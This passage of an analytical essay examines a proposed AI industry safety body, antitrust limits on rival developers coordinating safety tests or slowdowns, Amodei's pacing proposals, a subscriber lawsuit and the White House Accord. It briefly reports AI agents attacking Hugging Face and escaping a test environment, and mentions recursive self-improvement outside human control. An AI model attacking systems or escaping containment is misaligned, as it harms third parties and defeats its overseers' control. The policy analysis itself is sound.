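Australia could keep a model out of its own market, even though it can't close a data centre in Texas. If several countries with large markets did the same, developers would have a strong reason to meet a common standard, even without a US regulator.

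### Speed, expertise and the interests of the founders

Supporters of self-regulation argue that companies can act sooner than legislators. Nuclear operators did act quickly, founding INPO about nine months after Three Mile Island. By contrast, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the AI Office didn't gain its enforcement powers over general-purpose models until August 2026. A private body can also revise a test within weeks when a new model makes it useless. But industries don't always act quickly. The chemical industry took nearly five years after Bhopal to launch Responsible Care.

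The companies also have expertise that governments lack. Some of SAFA's planners doubt that the US government's testing centre has the resources to examine increasingly complex models. They may be right, but the government could pay for more staff or charge developers for tests. The lack of expertise is a better reason to involve the companies' engineers than to exclude officials.

The main objection is that the largest developers could write rules that protect their own position, most simply by imposing a fixed cost. An audit that costs $5 million a year would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. SAFA could avoid this by exempting models below a certain level of capability, and it reportedly plans to set standards for which models need assessment. The founders would then have to resist setting a threshold that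 covers their competitors' models but exempts their own cheaper ones.

Open-weight developers have a more serious complaint. If SAFA required developers to be able to withdraw a model after an incident, no open-weight developer could comply, however safe its model was. Some people in the industry already fear that SAFA will become a barrier to competitors, especially open-weight developers, who may have little say in its standards. A withdrawal rule might be right for the most dangerous models, but companies that sell closed models shouldn't decide alone whether to adopt it.

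SAFA could also leave out the developers whose conduct matters most. Li reports that Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though they could be assessed later if their models became capable enough. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and wants each company to be responsible for its own products. A private body can't compel him to take part, and it has even less influence over developers in China. If outsiders gain ground, the members will be tempted to loosen their rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

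The two complaints conflict, because SAFA could shut competitors out only if its approval mattered a great deal, and then no developer could safely ignore it. The risk of entrenchment would therefore grow if governments or insurers began to require SAFA's approval. Before requiring it, they could insist that the founders hold only a minority of board seats, that the standards be free for anyone to read, and that a developer be able to appeal to someone its competitors didn't appoint.

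## Competition law and the line between cooperation and collusion

SAFA's founders also have to consider whether competitors may lawfully make such agreements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to the same customers, and competition law (antitrust law in the United States) limits what such companies can agree to do. They can probably agree on a test for dangerous behaviour, but they probably can't agree to build new models more slowly unless a government permits or requires it.

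### Why courts distrust agreements between rivals

Companies that agree not to compete can charge more, offer less or stop improving their products, which harms their customers. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines how competition law, mainly in the EU, applies to AI developers that want to cooperate on safety. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict or distort competition. Its American counterpart is Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The EU rule applies to any foreign company with customers in the EU, and so to nearly every frontier developer.

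The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Customers can also sue, sometimes for far more than the fine. Hua and Belfield mention a £14 billion British claim against Mastercard, brought on behalf of 46 million consumers after an EU decision that imposed no fine. In the United States, customers who win can collect three times their losses. Hua and Belfield warn that legal uncertainty alone could discourage companies from cooperating.

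Safety cooperation is hard to tell from a cartel partly because both need to monitor their members and punish cheating. Without these measures, each member of a price-fixing cartel would do better by secretly undercutting the others, just as a developer in the prisoner's dilemma would do better by rushing. A regulator who finds six companies monitoring each other's training runs can't tell from the monitoring alone whether they are enforcing a safety standard or protecting their profits.

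*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains the two ways American courts judge agreements between rivals. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without considering their effects. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to slow development could count as a limit on output. If a court saw it only as that, it would be unlikely to uphold the agreement, even if the safety argument were compelling.

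In 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an association can't defend a restriction on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price because it thought cheap design work would endanger the public. AI developers who defend a joint slowdown on the grounds that racing is unsafe would have to overcome this precedent.

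The text of EU law is more flexible. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided that the agreement restricts competition no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate it. Developers could argue that a safer product is progress, but they would still have to show that they couldn't have achieved the same safety separately.

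### Four kinds of agreement

Hua and Belfield sort 14 forms of cooperation into two groups. The first group, which includes exchanging information, setting standards and monitoring each other, builds trust now. The second, which includes OpenAI's promise to assist a careful rival and the windfall clause, would take effect only when AI is much more advanced, and could require a company to give up large profits or effectively shut down. Hua and Belfield conclude that several of the 14 could infringe Article 101, but think companies can avoid serious problems by structuring them carefully. The table applies the same approach to four agreements that developers have made or discussed. Its ratings are rough and assume that no government has required the agreement.

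| Agreement | Example | Legal risk | What the risk depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exchanging threat data** | A warning about a jailbreak | Low | Whether the warning reveals future products |
| **Setting test standards** | A common test for help with bioweapons | Low to moderate | Whether the standard shuts out competitors |
| **Agreeing on release dates** | No new models before March | High | Whether each company still decides for itself |
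| **Agreeing to slow development** | A shared cap on computing power for training | Very high | Whether a court sees anything beyond a limit on output |

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, set a useful precedent for threat data with a joint statement on sharing cybersecurity information. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the agencies considered properly designed sharing unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They were referring to technical information, such as the signature of an attack or a way to block it, and not to prices, costs, output, customers or business plans.

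Most of what the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange is technical information of this kind. Sharing a prompt that defeats several companies' safeguards helps rivals protect their users and reveals little about anyone's plans. Warnings about what the Forum calls "capabilities of concern" carry more legal risk, because they can also reveal a future product. A company could reduce that risk by giving the warning to a government testing body, which could pass on only what other developers need to defend themselves.

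The 2014 statement doesn't cover agreements about the pace of development, the capabilities of models or the timing of releases. Even for threat data, it only describes how the agencies would use their own discretion. Judges may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs and state governments can still sue. Congress gave firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted exchanges of threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law but kept the ban on price-fixing and on sharing plans for future competition.

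Sharing threat data can also harm competition if only favoured companies receive it. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* gives the example of Project Glasswing, a consortium in which Anthropic uses its Mythos model to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members can use a model that others can't. Limiting access to a powerful hacking tool is sensible, but a company left out could reasonably ask who chose the members and why.

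Test standards raise the same worry more strongly. AI Central points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited about 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The proposal to approve it failed by four votes, officially because of fire risks. A manufacturer of plastic conduit sued and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988. Open-weight developers might bring a similar case if makers of closed models used a standards body to exclude them. SAFA needs free standards and impartial appeals anyway, and these would make such a case less likely.

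Agreeing on release dates restricts competition more than agreeing on safety tests, because it fixes when customers get a product. Developers can avoid most of this problem by agreeing on the tests a model must pass and letting each company set its own schedule. A demanding test may delay everyone's models, but a company that improves its safety work can still release sooner. With a common release date, it would gain nothing by finishing early.

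Competition authorities have also penalised companies for agreeing to slow innovation, even without any price-fixing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard design for a tank's filler neck. AI developers who agreed to hold back a technology that might cause harm would have a better purpose than the carmakers, who held back one that would have reduced it. But the developers would still be agreeing not to compete on technical progress.

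### A letter, an essay and a request for a waiver

The question became urgent in July 2026, when senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors.

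Dario Amodei of Anthropic took up the phrase on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had two reasons for wanting to slow down, which were that AI was speeding up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He didn't want to halt training, but thought "even an extra year or two" before models became dangerously capable could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

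1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

A company can take the first step alone, as Anthropic promised to do, but antitrust law gets in the way of the second. Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and wanted the government to mediate or at least enable talks between companies. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes his request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

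Holland & Knight interprets the essay to mean that coordination could extend to limits on computing power, on the structure of training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI. A waiver that covered only conversations wouldn't clearly protect an agreement to slow down together in any of these ways.

Other executives publicly agreed with Amodei, though not on every point. Sam Altman accepted the need to pace frontier development. Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse of a released model but would do little about a model that causes trouble inside the company, as OpenAI's agents had done in July.

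OpenAI then said it needed no waiver. Claims Journal reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, compared the company's several weeks of safety talks with Anthropic and Google to cooperation between airlines. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the talks seemed to concern safety measures rather than a broader agreement to slow or halt development. Lehane and Amodei could both be right about the law, because a joint slowdown would need permission that the talks, as described, don't.

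### Officials see little need for an exemption

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was suspicious of AI companies that wanted both regulation and protection from antitrust law. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, as quoted by Mondaq. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes him as doubting the companies' sincerity.

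Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law left enough room for safety work, pointed to the 2014 statement as a model, and promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance. Woodward may not have the final say, because President Trump had nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the division (The Legal 500, *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*, 2026).

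Former officials mostly agreed with them. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that companies didn't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law didn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Lina Khan, who had chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws already dealt with dangerous or defective products. Khan's answer works better for a product that harms its buyers than for a catastrophe that could bankrupt the company before it had compensated anyone.

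Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect only the sharing of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The Forum's members already share similar information. By mid-September the bill had reportedly become part of the annual defence bill. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies feared a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

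For most safety work, guidance would probably be enough. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that the agencies should explain how existing law applies. Some suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One expert thought the 1978 engineers' case might prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all. If so, guidance could clarify the rules for sharing threat information and tests but couldn't make a naked agreement to slow down legal.

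In December 2024, the agencies withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000. Ferguson complained that the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Neither a replacement nor guidance specific to AI safety seems to have appeared by early December.

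A new general guideline might not help the leading developers much. One proposal to the agencies would protect research collaborations whose members have up to 25% of the market, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together almost certainly have more.

Some evidence suggests that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages useful cooperation. An article in Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". The developers that pool information about distillation reportedly share less than they might because of antitrust concerns. But these are the companies' own explanations, and a company that prefers not to share can easily blame the law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks developers have more legal room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests.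 A company could test this by sending the Justice Department a precise plan and publishing the reply.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*, 2026). The plaintiffs claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide.

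They argue that most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's essay. They also cite the employees' July statement. They say competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the principle in the engineers' case.

According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They therefore have the harder task of proving that the companies made an agreement, since American law allows rivals to notice each other's conduct and independently do the same.

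The plaintiffs' evidence looks thin so far. Public support for an essay doesn't specify how much anyone will slow down, and Musk said he doubted that research would slow at all. It may also be hard to show that subscribers lost anything or that a plan to restrict output worked, because major releases continued at a rapid pace in October and November. The private talks that Lehane confirmed could be more important. If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs can ask for records of what the companies discussed.

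The Legal 500's November update mentions the suit only as a new case, and courts seldom decide within three months whether such a claim can go forward. Even a weak lawsuit could make companies more cautious about meeting. An early dismissal would make them less cautious, especially if the judge explained why talking about safety isn't an agreement to restrict output.

### What the White House Accord changes

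Eleven days after the lawsuit, the signatories of the White House Accord promised to meet regularly and agree on standards. President Trump's signature probably changes little in law, even if it looks like permission. A president can't suspend the Sherman Act by signing a voluntary agreement.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in 1940, in a case against oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to keep prices high. The companies said government officials had known of the scheme and approved. The Court held that such approval gave them no immunity because they hadn't followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining immunity.

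Such procedures still exist. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims, subject to the attorney general's approval. The Accord doesn't seem to use this procedure. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits the damages that registered joint research ventures may have to pay, but Holland & Knight consider its protection only partial for agreements on pace.

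In practice the meetings may be legally safer than before, because a federal agency would look foolish if it sued companies merely for attending meetings the president had asked them to hold. Subscribers and state governments could still sue, and the companies can't use the meetings as cover for fixing release dates. They would be wise to follow the general advice in the Mondaq commentary, which is to define the collaboration narrowly, exchange little sensitive information and keep making their own business decisions. Publishing the agenda and the standards they adopt would also help.

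### Pauses that needed no agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026 without waiting for permission. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. According to a Fortune headline on 26 September, OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after agents had escaped from another test environment. In late November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first long stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is otherwise hostile to him, quotes the announcement.

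Antitrust law generally lets a company slow its own development for any reason. The law could become relevant if a company makes its pause conditional on what its rivals do, because "we will wait six weeks if you do" starts to sound like an offer. The FTC has acted against companies that invited competitors to raise prices, even when nobody accepted. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety efforts is less risky than an invitation to delay releases, because a company can match a rival's safety tests without restricting its own output. But the conditional promises that work best in the two-developer game also look most like negotiation.

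The pauses count against the view that competition makes any slowdown impossible. But they lasted only weeks, and at least OpenAI's followed embarrassing failures that the company needed to fix anyway. They don't show that a company would accept the losses from a much longer delay to reduce a risk that falls mainly on other people. Amodei wanted an extra year or two, which is much longer than six weeks, and the case for an agreement depends on that difference.

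### Would a joint slowdown be worth it?

Supporters of a joint slowdown can accept nearly everything antitrust lawyers say about cartels and still think AI is an exception. If each company would rather slow down but expects to lose by doing so alone, competition leaves them all worse off. The public may be worse off too, since it would suffer most in a catastrophe. As in the prisoner's dilemma, trust alone can't fix this, so the companies need an agreement with penalties. Under current law, a court would probably refuse to enforce such an agreement and might punish the companies for making it.

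Opponents reply that every cartel justifies itself by citing the harm competition does. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's plan would burden young companies and help large ones like Anthropic. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) compares the plan to a familiar tactic in which a company accepts a restriction and then asks the state to impose it on rivals for whom it will be more expensive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning it, and a company in the lead has an obvious reason to want everyone to slow down.

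Amodei may well be sincere, but the public could still lose from such an agreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a joint six-month delay costs the public $200 billion in delayed benefits, and that a catastrophe would cost $20 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. A judge has no good way to estimate that reduction. The companies are also poorly placed to decide, because others would bear most of the $200 billion, and the companies could even profit from the delay if weaker competition let them raise prices. Their willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence that the agreement is good for everyone else.

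We could learn more about the companies' motives from the terms of a slowdown agreement. Companies that mainly wanted safety should accept an agreement that ended on a fixed date, let outsiders inspect compliance and left each company free to cut its prices. They should also be willing to use the extra time for safety work that outsiders could check. A group that wanted the slowdown but resisted these conditions would look much more like a cartel. A slowdown wouldn't necessarily raise prices, because a company that trains less has more computing power available to serve its customers. That could make today's models cheaper while delaying better ones.

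Developers outside the agreement pose a more practical problem, because a group that slows down alone can gain no more time than the length of its lead. If the outsiders are four months behind and keep going at full speed while the members slow to half speed, the outsiders catch up after eight months. By then the members have gained four months compared with their old schedule. If the members slow down less, the outsiders take longer to catch up, but the total gain is still four months. Epoch AI's May estimate of how far open-weight models lagged was also four months, far short of Amodei's year or two.

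The members could gain more time if something also slowed the outsiders. If the outsiders moved at three-quarters speed, they would take 16 months to catch up and the members would gain eight months. Amodei evidently sees the problem. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China, protecting models from theft and preventing unauthorised distillation. These measures might preserve the lead, but they could also convince Chinese developers that the Americans want to win the race rather than slow it, which would make his third step harder.

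A law that applied to every developer in a country would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal limit haven't made an agreement with each other. It would also bind developers that don't want to cooperate, and elected officials rather than competitors would decide how much delay the public should accept. In September, Amodei had already called regulation the most effective method. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he set out five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people in control. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

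Regulation can also protect large companies, as Il Foglio warns, but a wish for such protection doesn't explain some of Amodei's proposals well. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz worries more that companies could satisfy the required risk reports and tests on paper without becoming safer.

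Congress could exempt less capable models, as SAFA might, and let the Justice Department approve specific joint safety measures for a fixed period and on public terms. Neither seems likely soon, given the president's opposition to AI guardrails. Until then, American developers can share threats and tests at modest legal risk and can slow down individually, but a binding agreement to slow down together would risk triple damages.
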